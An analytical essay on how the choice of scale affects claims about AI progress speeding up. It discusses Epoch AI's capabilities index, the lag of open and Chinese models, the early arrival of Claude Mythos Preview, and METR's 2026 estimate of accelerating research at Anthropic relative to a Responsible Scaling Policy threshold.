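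Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check, because models without reasoning also crossed the disputed range. The highest score among these models rose from GPT-4's 126.2 in March 2023 to 130 in June 2024, or 3 points a year, and then to GPT-4.5's 137.6 by February 2025, or 11 points a year. Because their progress sped up without reasoning, the supposed cause, the scores favour Lewis's explanation or some other improvement in training. But GPT-4's score is uncertain, and at the low end of its interval, 120.8, the earlier pace would have been 7 points a year and the change much smaller.

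Meta's models show the opposite pattern. They gained about 15 points in the year from Llama 2, released in July 2023, to the largest Llama 3.1 model, which scored 129. Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored 133, so the pace fell to about 6 points a year. A stretched scale should have raised the pace in that range, but difficulties at this one company could easily explain the slowdown.

Researchers could also recalculate the ECI using only benchmarks that came out before 2024. If the bend survived, the newer benchmarks could not have caused it. If it disappeared, the change could still be real, because throwing away half the data adds noise, and Lewis points out that adding noise until a finding vanishes doesn't refute it.

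A better test would run one fixed set of tasks on models from before and after 2024. The tasks should separate stronger models from weaker ones about equally well at every level of difficulty, and range from easy ones that GPT-4 sometimes fails to hard ones that the newest models sometimes pass. They should also include work that a computer can't mark, such as legal advice or editing. If progress sped up on the mathematics and programming tasks but not on the rest, the speed-up would be real for those subjects, but the ECI would exaggerate it for AI in general.

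## What can be said about a jump without choosing a scale?

Every test of a speed-up compares distances on some scale, so a sceptic can always attribute the speed-up to the choice of scale. The order of models' scores avoids this objection, because a model that outscores another in percentages also outscores it in log-odds and on any other scale that preserves order. The date when a developer first reached a given model's score is therefore the same on every such scale.

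Suppose two developers take the same test:

| Month | Developer | Success rate (%) | Log-odds | Log of success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 30 | −0.85 | −1.20 |
| 9 | B | 30 | −0.85 | −1.20 |
| 12 | A | 60 | 0.41 | −0.51 |
| 15 | B | 60 | 0.41 | −0.51 |
| 20 | B | 80 | 1.39 | −0.22 |

A's first record stood for 12 months and its second for 8. B reached 30% nine months after A, and 60% three months after A. B took 6 months to get from 30% to 60%, while A took 12. These figures are the same in all three columns because each comes from picking score levels and comparing the dates they were reached, without measuring the size of any gain.

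### How long a record stood

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for longer than any other model has. Epoch AI counts 352 days from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. OpenAI's o1 led for the next-longest time, 98 days. The 17 models that took the lead after GPT-4, up to June 2026, kept it for a median of about seven weeks.

A model can hold the record for a long time because it was a big advance or because its rivals improved slowly. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives both explanations, describing GPT-4 as an outlier when it came out and competition as much fiercer since. A model 10 points ahead of its rivals keeps the record for a year if they gain 10 points a year, but for only six months if they gain 20. GPT-4's run shows that nobody else matched it for almost a year, but not how far it was ahead of the earlier trend.

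How long a model holds the record also depends on noisy scores, so new data can reorder the models even though a change of scale can't. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 161.3, and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June. Both estimates have intervals from about 158 to 170, so a tiny revision could have put Claude Fable 5 ahead and ended GPT-5.5 Pro's run after 47 days. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, and says that several runs would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

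### How far behind the others are

Economists have long compared countries by asking how many years ago the richer one was where the poorer one is now. Sicherl (1999), in *A New Perspective in Comparative Analysis of Information Society Indicators*, turned this into a general statistic, the S-distance:

S-distance = date when one series reached a level − date when the other reached the same level

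Sicherl's example is the number of internet hosts per 10,000 inhabitants. At the end of 1996, Slovenia had 69.5 and Finland 612.1. By August 1999, Slovenia had 116.3 and Finland 930.5. The difference had grown from 543 hosts to 814, but the ratio had fallen from 8.8 to 8.0, so whether Slovenia was catching up depended on the scale. The time lag between the two countries is the same on either scale, and it shows Slovenia falling further behind. Finland had passed Slovenia's 1996 level 2.9 years earlier and its 1999 level 4.8 years earlier.

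The scale still matters a little, because finding when Finland passed 116.3 requires estimating values between its year-end figures. Using an exponential curve instead of a straight line for those estimates shortens the 4.8 years by about three weeks.

Measuring gaps in years also lets us compare different kinds of quantities. In 1997, Italy was 18.3 years ahead of Slovenia in GDP per person but 1.6 years behind in internet hosts.

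Epoch AI uses the same idea to compare open-weight models with closed ones. For each day from January to May 2026, it took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the record-holder was not significantly better. To judge significance, it redrew the benchmark scores at random many times and recalculated the index each time. The open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher than the record-holder in at least 5% of these trials. Only the order of the two models matters within each trial, so rescaling the finished index would not change the result.

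On average, the open models were four months behind. The lag rises to six months if an open model's best estimate must be strictly higher than that of the model it is catching up with. Epoch AI also reports an average gap of 8 points, which, unlike the lag in months, depends on the scale.

Epoch AI compared American and Chinese models and found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range from 4 to 14. It treated models within one ECI point of each other as equal. The size of a point depends on the scale, so this tolerance makes the measured lag depend slightly on the scale too.

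Because companies release models weeks or months apart, a follower rarely gets exactly the same score as an earlier leader. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 lists three ways to measure the lag anyway: compare the follower with the next leader above it, compare it with the next one below, or fit smooth lines to both groups. The blogger prefers fitted lines, but they require a scale. The other two methods need only the order of the scores, and together they give a range for the lag. For example, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 152.7 in June 2026. Its score falls between those of two successive record-holders, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which came out 8.3 and 6.9 months before it.

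The measured lag depends more on the choice of test than on the choice between those two leaders. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older. On the ECI, GPT-5.4 is 3.5 points ahead of GLM-5.2. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Companies can train for public tests, so the longer figure may be more accurate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag for cybersecurity at 6 to 7 months in October 2026.

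Averaging several tests can reintroduce a choice of scale without anyone noticing. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides recent history into eras and averages a few benchmarks for each, after setting the best result to 100. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, o1-preview. In the era of AI agents, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues describe the catch-up time as halving with each era, although the drop from 8.5 months is somewhat less than half.

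Rescaling such an average after calculating it doesn't change the catch-up times, but rescaling the individual tests before averaging may. Suppose one model scores 90 and 30 on two tests, and another scores 55 on both. The first has the higher average, 60 against 55. If we average the logarithms of the scores instead, the second model is ahead.

### Who crossed the same stretch faster

Two lags are enough to compare how fast American and Chinese developers advanced. Chinese developers first passed GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after its release. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed OpenAI's o3 in January 2026, about 9 months after o3 came out. The lag shrank by about five months because Chinese companies took about 20 months to get from GPT-4's level to o3's, while American companies had taken 25.

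The levels are the same for both groups, so no change of scale can reverse this result. Noise could reverse it, since Kimi K2.5 beat o3 by only 1.3 points. The result doesn't mean that Chinese companies are better at making new advances, because a follower can learn from existing models.

One developer's progress is faster than another's on any scale if it covers at least the same range of scores in less time. For example, going from 38% to 62% in eight months is faster than going from 40% to 60% in ten. But if one developer goes from 20% to 40% and the other from 60% to 80%, nobody can compare their speeds without choosing a scale.

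A shorter lag doesn't always mean a smaller gap. Sicherl notes that, other things being equal, the time distance, or lag, falls as the growth rate rises. An 8-point gap on the ECI is 16 months of progress at 6 points a year, but about 7 months at 14 points a year. If the whole field speeds up, followers that stay 8 points behind will appear to catch up when the gap is measured in months.

### The same score from less computing power

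Reading across also works when the horizontal axis is computation. Suppose an old training method needs 100 units of computation to score 60%, and a new method needs 10. The old method needs ten times as much. Researchers call this factor the compute-equivalent gain, and it is still ten if they convert the scores to log-odds.

The gain can also be converted into years. If developers increase their computing power fivefold every year, a tenfold increase takes 1.4 years. A new method that is equivalent to a tenfold increase is therefore 1.4 years ahead of the old one. This calculation doesn't use the size of any gain in capability.

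Epoch AI's scores and computing estimates provide a rough real example. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 141.8 in February 2025, and an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 142.0 in May. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 3.3 × 10^25 operations for the Claude model and 4.0 × 10^24 for R1, so DeepSeek reached nearly the same score with about an eighth of the computation. A better method can't be credited with the whole difference, because the two companies also used different data and DeepSeek had three more months to learn from others.

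The calculation becomes less certain when a new method beats the old one's best result, because an analyst then has to guess how the old method would improve with more computation. Suppose the old method reaches losses of 1.00, 0.80 and 0.70 with 1, 10 and 100 units of computation, and the new one reaches 0.65 with 100. If the part of the old method's loss above a floor of 0.60 keeps halving with each tenfold increase in computation, the old method will need 1,000 units to reach 0.65, so the gain is tenfold. If its loss instead levels off just above 0.65, no amount of computation will be enough.

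### Why the frontier's own pace needs a scale

Ranks record only order, so rescaling can't affect them. But they can't reveal a jump in a series of records, because every record beats the one before. The ranks are 1, 2, 3 and 4 whether the scores are 10, 20, 30 and 40 or 10, 11, 12 and 90. Ranks become informative when two developers' series overlap, because one developer's models can then fall between the other's.

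We can't compare the frontier's pace in two periods without choosing a scale, because the record never rises through the same levels twice. In the table of two developers, it rises from 30% to 60% in 12 months and then from 60% to 80% in 8, and nobody had been above 60% before the second period. The pace is 2.5 percentage points a month in both periods, but the second period is 17% faster in log-odds and 38% slower in the logarithm of the success rate.

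We therefore can't say whether the frontier is speeding up without choosing a scale. As the proof with release dates showed, some choice of scale will turn any rising series into a straight line. Timing how long followers take to cover the same ground doesn't solve the problem. If they take as long over the second stretch as over the first, the two stretches might be equal, or the followers might have changed pace too. The Chinese lag could have shrunk whether the frontier sped up, slowed down or kept the same pace.

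Another limitation is that lead times become known only in hindsight. When GPT-4 came out, nobody knew its record would last 352 days. For a record that still stands, we know only the minimum lead time.

Lags measured from the follower's level react slowly as well. Suppose the best open model is at a level that closed models passed four months ago. If a company releases a vastly better closed model tomorrow, the lag will still be four months. It will grow only if time passes and open models fail to catch up. *How far behind are open models?* assigns each gap to the date when an open model closes it, so that recent figures can be compared fairly with older ones. This means a gap that opened last week can't be counted yet. Forecasting how long a new lead will last would avoid the wait, but it would mean extending a trend, which again requires a scale.

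### How far the scale would have to bend

An analyst who can't avoid a scale can at least ask how strange another scale would have to be to remove the jump. Because a change of scale multiplies the slope ratio by the relative weight of the later points, a speed-up disappears when

average worth of a later point ÷ average worth of an earlier point = 1 ÷ slope ratio

If the slope ratio is 2, later points must be worth half as much as earlier ones on average. If the ratio is 1.25, they must be worth four-fifths as much, and if it is 10, a tenth as much.

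The same reasoning applies to a single early arrival. The device that made 100 years' worth of progress in 5 years would be on time only if each new unit of progress counted for a twentieth of an old one. That fraction is the time the step took divided by the years of past progress it contained.

Epoch AI's estimate that progress on the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024 is a less extreme case. The speedup disappears only if a point gained after that date is worth 53% as much as a point gained before it. Since 5 points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, a later doubling would then count for about half as much as an earlier one. It is easier to argue about whether that is reasonable than about scales in general.

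How a scale bends matters, as well as how much it bends on average. Suppose the scores in five successive years are 100, 110, 120, 140 and 160. If each point above 120 counts for half, the scores form a straight line, but only because the scale changes abruptly at 120, exactly where the pace changed. A scale on which points lose value gradually, by 38% for every 20 points, also makes the average pace equal before and after the score reaches 120. But the yearly gains on that scale are 11.2, 8.8, 12.4 and 7.6, so progress still speeds up abruptly in the middle.

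A sceptic who blames the scale for an abrupt speed-up must therefore explain why the scale changes so sharply at that score. Lewis, for example, suggests that steeper benchmarks arrived in 2024. But with only a few noisy records, an abrupt change can look much like a gradual one.

### Where the bending test comes from

Psychologists encountered this problem in experiments with two factors. Pedersen and colleagues describe one in which people learn a list of words either well or poorly and recall it after a short or long delay. The longer delay lowers recall by 16 percentage points among those who learned well and by 30 among those who learned poorly. This doesn't show that poorly learned memories fade faster, because nobody has measured memory strength on an interval scale. If recall fell from 91.5% to 75.5% in one group and from 60% to 30% in the other, the log-odds of recall fell by 1.25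 in both.

Loftus pointed out in 1978 that rescaling a chart can remove a difference in how fast two lines rise or fall, unless the lines cross. The claim that "AI progress is speeding up" has the same weakness as the claim that "poorly learned memories fade faster", because both compare changes on different parts of a scale.

Some psychologists respond by trying several scales. *Behavioral measures of attention and cognitive control during a new auditory working memory paradigm* repeats its analysis with accuracy, response times and log response times, and gets the same result each time. This is reassuring, but a scale nobody tried could still give a different result. Bond and Lang's work on school tests went further by searching for the rescalings that changed the reading gap most.

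Bond and Lang (2019) applied the argument to happiness surveys and showed that almost any finding can be reversed by some order-preserving rescaling. Kaiser and Vendrik (2021), in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research*, replied that most such reversals require people to use the answer scale very unevenly. Some findings can't be reversed. If one group is more likely than another to answer at least 3, at least 4, and so on at every cut-off, the first group is happier on every order-preserving scale.

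Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, then put a number on the bending. They look at the gaps between neighbouring answers and calculate

bending = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ largest standard deviation possible

The result is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. For each published finding, they search for the smallest amount of bending that reverses it.

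To find out how much bending is realistic, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked people in Britain and the United States to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. The respondents then moved sliders along a line to show how far apart they had imagined the eleven answers. After excluding careless answers and correcting for people who hadn't moved the sliders far enough, the researchers found an average bending of 0.17. Other methods mostly gave somewhat lower figures.

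Kaiser and Lepinteur applied the test to 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. Bending the scale by a plausible amount could reverse about a quarter of the results, and bending it without limit could reverse about 60%. So more than half of the reversible results would reverse only with an implausibly large bend.

The direction of an effect held up much better under rescaling than its relative size. For example, the finding that unemployment makes people less satisfied was fairly robust, but the amount of income that would compensate for it varied widely, even when the satisfaction scale was bent by a plausible amount. A ratio of slopes also compares sizes, so the claim that AI improved twice as fast in the second of two periods needs much stronger support than the claim that it improved in both, which survives every rescaling.

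The number 0.17 can't be applied to AI indices, because Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure depends on how many steps the scale has. In the example with scores from 100 to 160, counting each point above 120 as half a point gives a bending of 0.16 with steps of 10 points but 0.05 with steps of 1 point.

A bigger difficulty is that survey respondents can explain how they used a scale, but ECI points come from a fitted curve, and nobody had particular distances in mind. The nearest equivalent might be to ask people who use AI at work to compare successive upgrades without seeing the models' names, and to place each upgrade on a line according to how much it helped.

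## Did AI progress jump in 2026, and how much of the answer depends on the scale?

Two claims shaped the argument about AI progress in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was well above the trend of earlier Claude models. The company gave the model only to selected partners because it was so good at hacking. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Most of the public evidence for both claims comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

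### How early was Mythos Preview?

In its technical report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview lay 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, lay only 1.0 point above the line, which is less than a month ahead and within the margin of error.

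Other measurements of Mythos Preview gave quite different answers:

| Measure | Result | Main reason it differs from five months |
|---|---|---|
| AECI slope ratio, counted from Opus 4.5 | 1.86 | Breakpoint |
| AECI slope ratio, counted from Opus 4.6 | 4.28 | Breakpoint |
| AECI scores converted to the public ECI | Near the trend | Baseline or benchmark mix |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | 7 months early (3 to 13) | Benchmark mix |
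| METR's time horizon, in doublings | From worse than Opus 4.6 to 6 months early | Noise |
| Time horizon predicted from the AECI, in hours | Added more than all earlier progress | Scale |

The slope ratios come from the system card, or technical report, that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview. Anthropic fitted two straight lines joined at a chosen model, and repeated this for each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year when the lines join at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 when they join at Opus 4.6.

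These ratios can differ widely even though they describe the same early arrival. Suppose every model up to the join is exactly on trend, and the newest model comes out T months later and D months early. It has then made T + D months' worth of progress in T months, so

slope ratio = (T + D) ÷ T = 1 + D ÷ T

Mythos Preview came 2.0 months after Opus 4.6 and 4.4 months after Opus 4.5. If it was 5.1 months early, the formula gives a ratio of 3.6 from Opus 4.6 and 2.2 from Opus 4.5. The published ratios are further apart because the earlier models don't lie exactly on the line. If later models had kept this lead but improved at the old pace, the ratio measured over a full year would have fallen to 1.4.

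The slope ratio of 4.28 is weak evidence of how fast progress will be next year, because it is based on a two-month period with one model at each end. Anthropic also warned that it did not know whether the trend would continue.

### Different tests and different rivals

Anthropic was most uncertain about its choice of benchmarks. The AECI combines hundreds of them, mostly internal, and most were too easy for Mythos Preview. Another reasonable selection could have given more or less weight to the model's strengths. Anthropic checked the slope ratio by leaving out families of benchmarks and found it fairly stable, but also reported that the size of the bend varied significantly across its checks.

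The technologist Ramez Naam used a Claude model to convert the AECI scores to the public ECI, and found Mythos Preview close to the trend. The conversion may contain errors, since its score for Claude 3 Opus doesn't match the public one. But stretching or shifting the whole scale could not have removed the jump, so either the conversion was nonlinear or Naam compared the model with something other than Anthropic's earlier models. If OpenAI or Google was already ahead, the model could be above Anthropic's trend but close to the industry's.

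For hacking, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks into a separate index using a modified version of the ECI method. Mythos Preview came about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Some people had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, partly because they were looking at tests of an early version of Mythos Preview. That version was close to GPT-5.5, but the one Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger. Many of the first benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so a large difference in skill could produce only a small difference in score. The gap became clear when researchers released harder benchmarks.

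The index mostly measures how well a model exploits a known weakness in software. Epoch AI found it much less clear that Mythos Preview was a large advance at finding weaknesses, and there was no unsaturated benchmark for that skill. Reports of serious weaknesses across 21 organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so people were searching much harder. In curl, heavily checked software that earlier AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

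Even a single benchmark can depend on very few underlying problems. Anthropic asked its models to exploit crashes in the Firefox browser, giving each model 250 attempts, five for each of 50 categories of crash. Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6, but almost every successful run used the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those bugs, Mythos Preview still outperformed the older models, so the two bugs don't explain its whole lead.

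The size of a jump depends on the older model's score as much as the new one's. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 weaknesses in real software, Anthropic's system card reports scores of 83% for Mythos Preview and 67% for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI used a revised score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which cuts Mythos Preview's lead from 16 percentage points to 9.

### Where noise ends and the scale begins

METR estimated the time horizon of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, so 16 hours is a gain of 0.4 doublings. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is 1.5 months of progress in two months, which puts the model half a month behind the trend. At 55 hours, it would be six months ahead, and at 8.5 hours, it would be worse than its predecessor. The figure for Opus 4.6 is also very uncertain, so these measurements can neither confirm nor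 refute the five-month lead on the AECI.

The linear relationship between the AECI and the logarithm of the horizon had predicted a horizon of 40.3 hours. Going from 12 hours to 40.3 is 1.75 doublings, or about six months of progress in two months, which agrees well with the index. In hours, the model would have added 28 to the record, more than twice as much as all earlier models together.

The UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network shows a similar effect of scale. *How good is Mythos?*, a post about Mythos Preview's hacking ability, notes that the model was the first to complete all 32 steps, in at least one of ten attempts. Epoch AI's index instead uses the average number of steps completed. Suppose each step succeeds independently, the attack ends at the first failure, and a new model raises the chance of success per step from 93% to 97%. The average number of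 completed steps then rises by two-thirds, from 12 to 20, while the chance of completing the whole attack nearly quadruples, from 10% to 38%.

People who disagreed about Mythos Preview mostly used fairly similar scales, though. The AECI, the ECI and the cyber index all use the same kind of logistic curve, and each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to a roughly constant number of points. People differed mainly in which tests they used, which models they compared and where they started counting.

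### Was Mythos Preview a step or the start of a faster pace?

By autumn, there were more Claude models to compare. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing researchers at Anthropic, and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They had scores for unreleased models, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

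METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Using all the evidence, including non-public evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

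Including unreleased models helps to distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change of pace. In Mowshowitz's view, adding the unreleased models rules out that explanation, and it raises the estimated slope ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

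A step and a faster pace could both have occurred. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a step at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the scores well. Simple arithmetic gives a similar result. If five of the 23 months' worth of progress came at once with Mythos Preview, the other 18 took a year, which is 1.5 times the earlier pace. A forecaster who expects no further steps should extend the 1.5 pace, while one who treats the whole rise as a trend should use 1.9.

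### The curve inside the index

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, which gave slope ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The choice of scale matters most here because the assumed distribution of difficulty determines how much ability each extra percentage point represents. The next table uses an invented benchmark on which the best score rises from 50% to 80% in one year and to 97% in the next.

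| Assumed distribution of difficulty | Gain in ability, year 1 | Gain in ability, year 2 | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.39 | 2.09 | 1.5 |
| Bell curve | 0.84 | 1.04 | 1.2 |
| Long tail of very hard tasks | 1.13 | 1.99 | 1.8 |
| Long tail of very easy tasks | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.9 |

(The last two rows use the Gumbel distribution and its mirror image.) If a few tasks are far harder than the rest, a model has to improve a great deal to get from 80% to 97%, and progress seems to have sped up. If the unusual tasks are the easy ones, the same scores show a slight slowdown. An index with many benchmarks at different levels reduces this effect, but few benchmarks are hard enough for the newest Claude models. Bot Mutiny notes METR's warning that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

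METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 is thus a direct estimate of how much the answer depends on the scale, and it extends well below the statistical interval. All the estimates are above 1, so none of these assumptions turned the speed-up into a slowdown. But each estimate has its own statistical error. If the interval around 1.1 is proportionally as wide as the one around 1.9, it runs from about 0.9 to 1.6, which includes the possibility of no speed-up.

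### Could a later point be worth half an earlier one?

The 1.9-fold speed-up disappears only if an AECI point gained since October 2025 is worth, on average, 53% as much as an earlier one. A later doubling of the time horizon would likewise have to count for 53% of an earlier doubling. Because 2^0.53 is about 1.44, going from 5 hours to 10 would then be the same size of advance as going from 20 minutes to 29 was earlier.

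METR's own alternatives come close to this. Relative to the main analysis, which gives a slope ratio of 1.9, the assumption that gives a ratio of 1.1 makes later points worth 58% (1.1 ÷ 1.9) of earlier ones. A scale that fits the benchmark scores about as well as the main one can therefore remove most of the speed-up.

Some evidence from outside the benchmarks also suggests that later points are worth less. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons predicted from the ECI with the lengths of real research tasks that models complete inside AI companies. At a success rate of 80%, the predictions are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. An error by a constant factor would not affect a jump measured in doublings, but Naam finds that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's horizon on real work rose much more slowly from June to October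 than the predictions did. If that continues, a later point represents less additional research work than the earlier link between points and doublings implies. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, so models may simply be improving faster at benchmark tasks.

OpenAI's progress is evidence that the scale doesn't explain all of Anthropic's speed-up. On Anthropic's chart, Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February 2026, so the speed-up in October 2025 began at roughly 150. OpenAI's record on the public ECI rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 161.3 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 16 points a year, which is close to the pace of the industry's record before GPT-5. Counting each point above 150 as half a point would remove Anthropic's speed-up, but it would also cut OpenAI's pace to 8 points a year. A sceptic would then have to explain why OpenAI suddenly slowed by about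 half at the same level. The ECI and the AECI don't match point for point, however, and both comparisons use only a few models.

These comparisons make it plausible that the index exaggerates the speed-up, perhaps by enough that correcting it would bring the ratio below 1.5. Removing the speed-up entirely would require a scale with a large bend and a good explanation for OpenAI's results.

How much sales growth has sped up also depends on the scale, even though dollars have a true zero. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts the growth of Anthropic's revenue in the first three months of 2026 at an annualised 81-fold, compared with a longer-term trend of 10-fold a year. That is about eight times as fast if one compares those multiples, but 1.9 times as fast if one counts doublings, which is the usual way to compare exponential growth.

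### The speed-up depends on what came before

A slope ratio also rises if the earlier period was unusually slow, which Brinsa mentions as a possible reason for Anthropic's high figure. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's explanations were that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

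*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still active in November 2026, gives a fuller version of the argument about slow beginnings. The ECI record sped up in 2024 mostly because OpenAI's models improved faster, while Anthropic's showed no similar change at the time. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible on the public ECI even without internal models. If AI assistance had caused a second doubling across the industry, the record should now be rising four times as fast as before 2024, but each company seems to have doubled its pace only once. nostalgebraist therefore suspects that Anthropic was late to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, the method behind OpenAI's reasoning models.

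On this account, the acceleration is real, but it happened because one company caught up with a method that another already had. This explanation doesn't involve rescaling, and the scores alone can't show which explanation is right. METR had evidence about the causes but could not publish it.

### A threshold at exactly two

The difference between 1.4 and 2 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must take further precautions, includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. In April, Anthropic described this as roughly compressing two years of progress into one. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the version in force since July sets two conditions for reaching the threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI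 contributed much, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI automating research.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the effect of AI on its research at less than a doubling. In a private version that METR was allowed to read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and conceded that it might already have exceeded that figure. According to Brinsa, METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. A rule with a limit at 2 treats 1.97 differently from 2.03, but that difference is much smaller than the range of METR's own estimate, which went from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on what METR assumed about difficulty.

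The choice of baseline alone can determine whether Anthropic has reached the threshold. On METR's chart, the recent trend rises by about 29 AECI points a year. That is below the threshold at 1.85 times the baseline in the system card for Mythos Preview (15.7 points a year), but above it at 2.13 times the baseline in the report on Opus 4.7 (13.6 points a year). The two baselines come from separate fits, so their points may not be exactly equal, but both describe the same company up to early 2026. The policy's phrase "fastest sustained rate" would point to the higher baseline, but there is no agreement on how long a rate must last to count as sustained.

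Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In the document for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the overall pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the extra progress, AI alone would bring the pace to 1.8 times the old rate. That counts as a doubling due to AI if the rule requires AI to cause most of the doubling, but not if it requires AI to cause all of it.

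The word "speed-up" can also refer to different quantities. Cotra treats capability as depending on effective computation, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. On a logarithmic scale, the two growth rates add. Call them c for computation and m for methods. If c stays the same while the total doubles, methods must improve at a rate of

2 × (c + m) − c = 2m + c

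Methods must now improve at 2 + c ÷ m times their old rate m, where c is the growth contributed by computation. That is 2.5 times the old rate if computation contributed half as much growth as methods, and 3 times if it contributed equally.

Researchers must speed up by more than the methods they develop, because they also need computation for experiments. If progress on methods is proportional to the square root of labour times experiments, then making methods improve 3 times as fast with the same experiments requires 9 times as much labour. Cotra estimates roughly tenfold after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported about twelvefold.

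Anthropic's estimate in April had been much less dramatic. Its staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and Anthropic calculated that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times that uplift. So a company can report a fourfold or even twelvefold productivity gain without doubling its rate of progress. Cotra's calculation also assumes that capability grows steadily with the logarithm of effective computation. If each AECI point now requires less extra computation than before, doubling the pace of progress on the index takes a smaller speed-up in research.

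In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed an above-trend score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. This doesn't contradict METR's finding, because Google DeepMind and Anthropic may have progressed differently, or their indices may weight gains differently. On an index that gave recent gains 53% of the weight they have on the AECI, Anthropic's progress would also look steady. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to score both companies' models on the same index.

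The threshold concerns what current models will do for research, but the AECI can show only how fast earlier research progressed. Anthropic used this point in April to argue that the bend before Mythos Preview was not evidence that the model itself had affected research. The index can also react too late, because a model's effect on research shows up only after that research has produced results. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.
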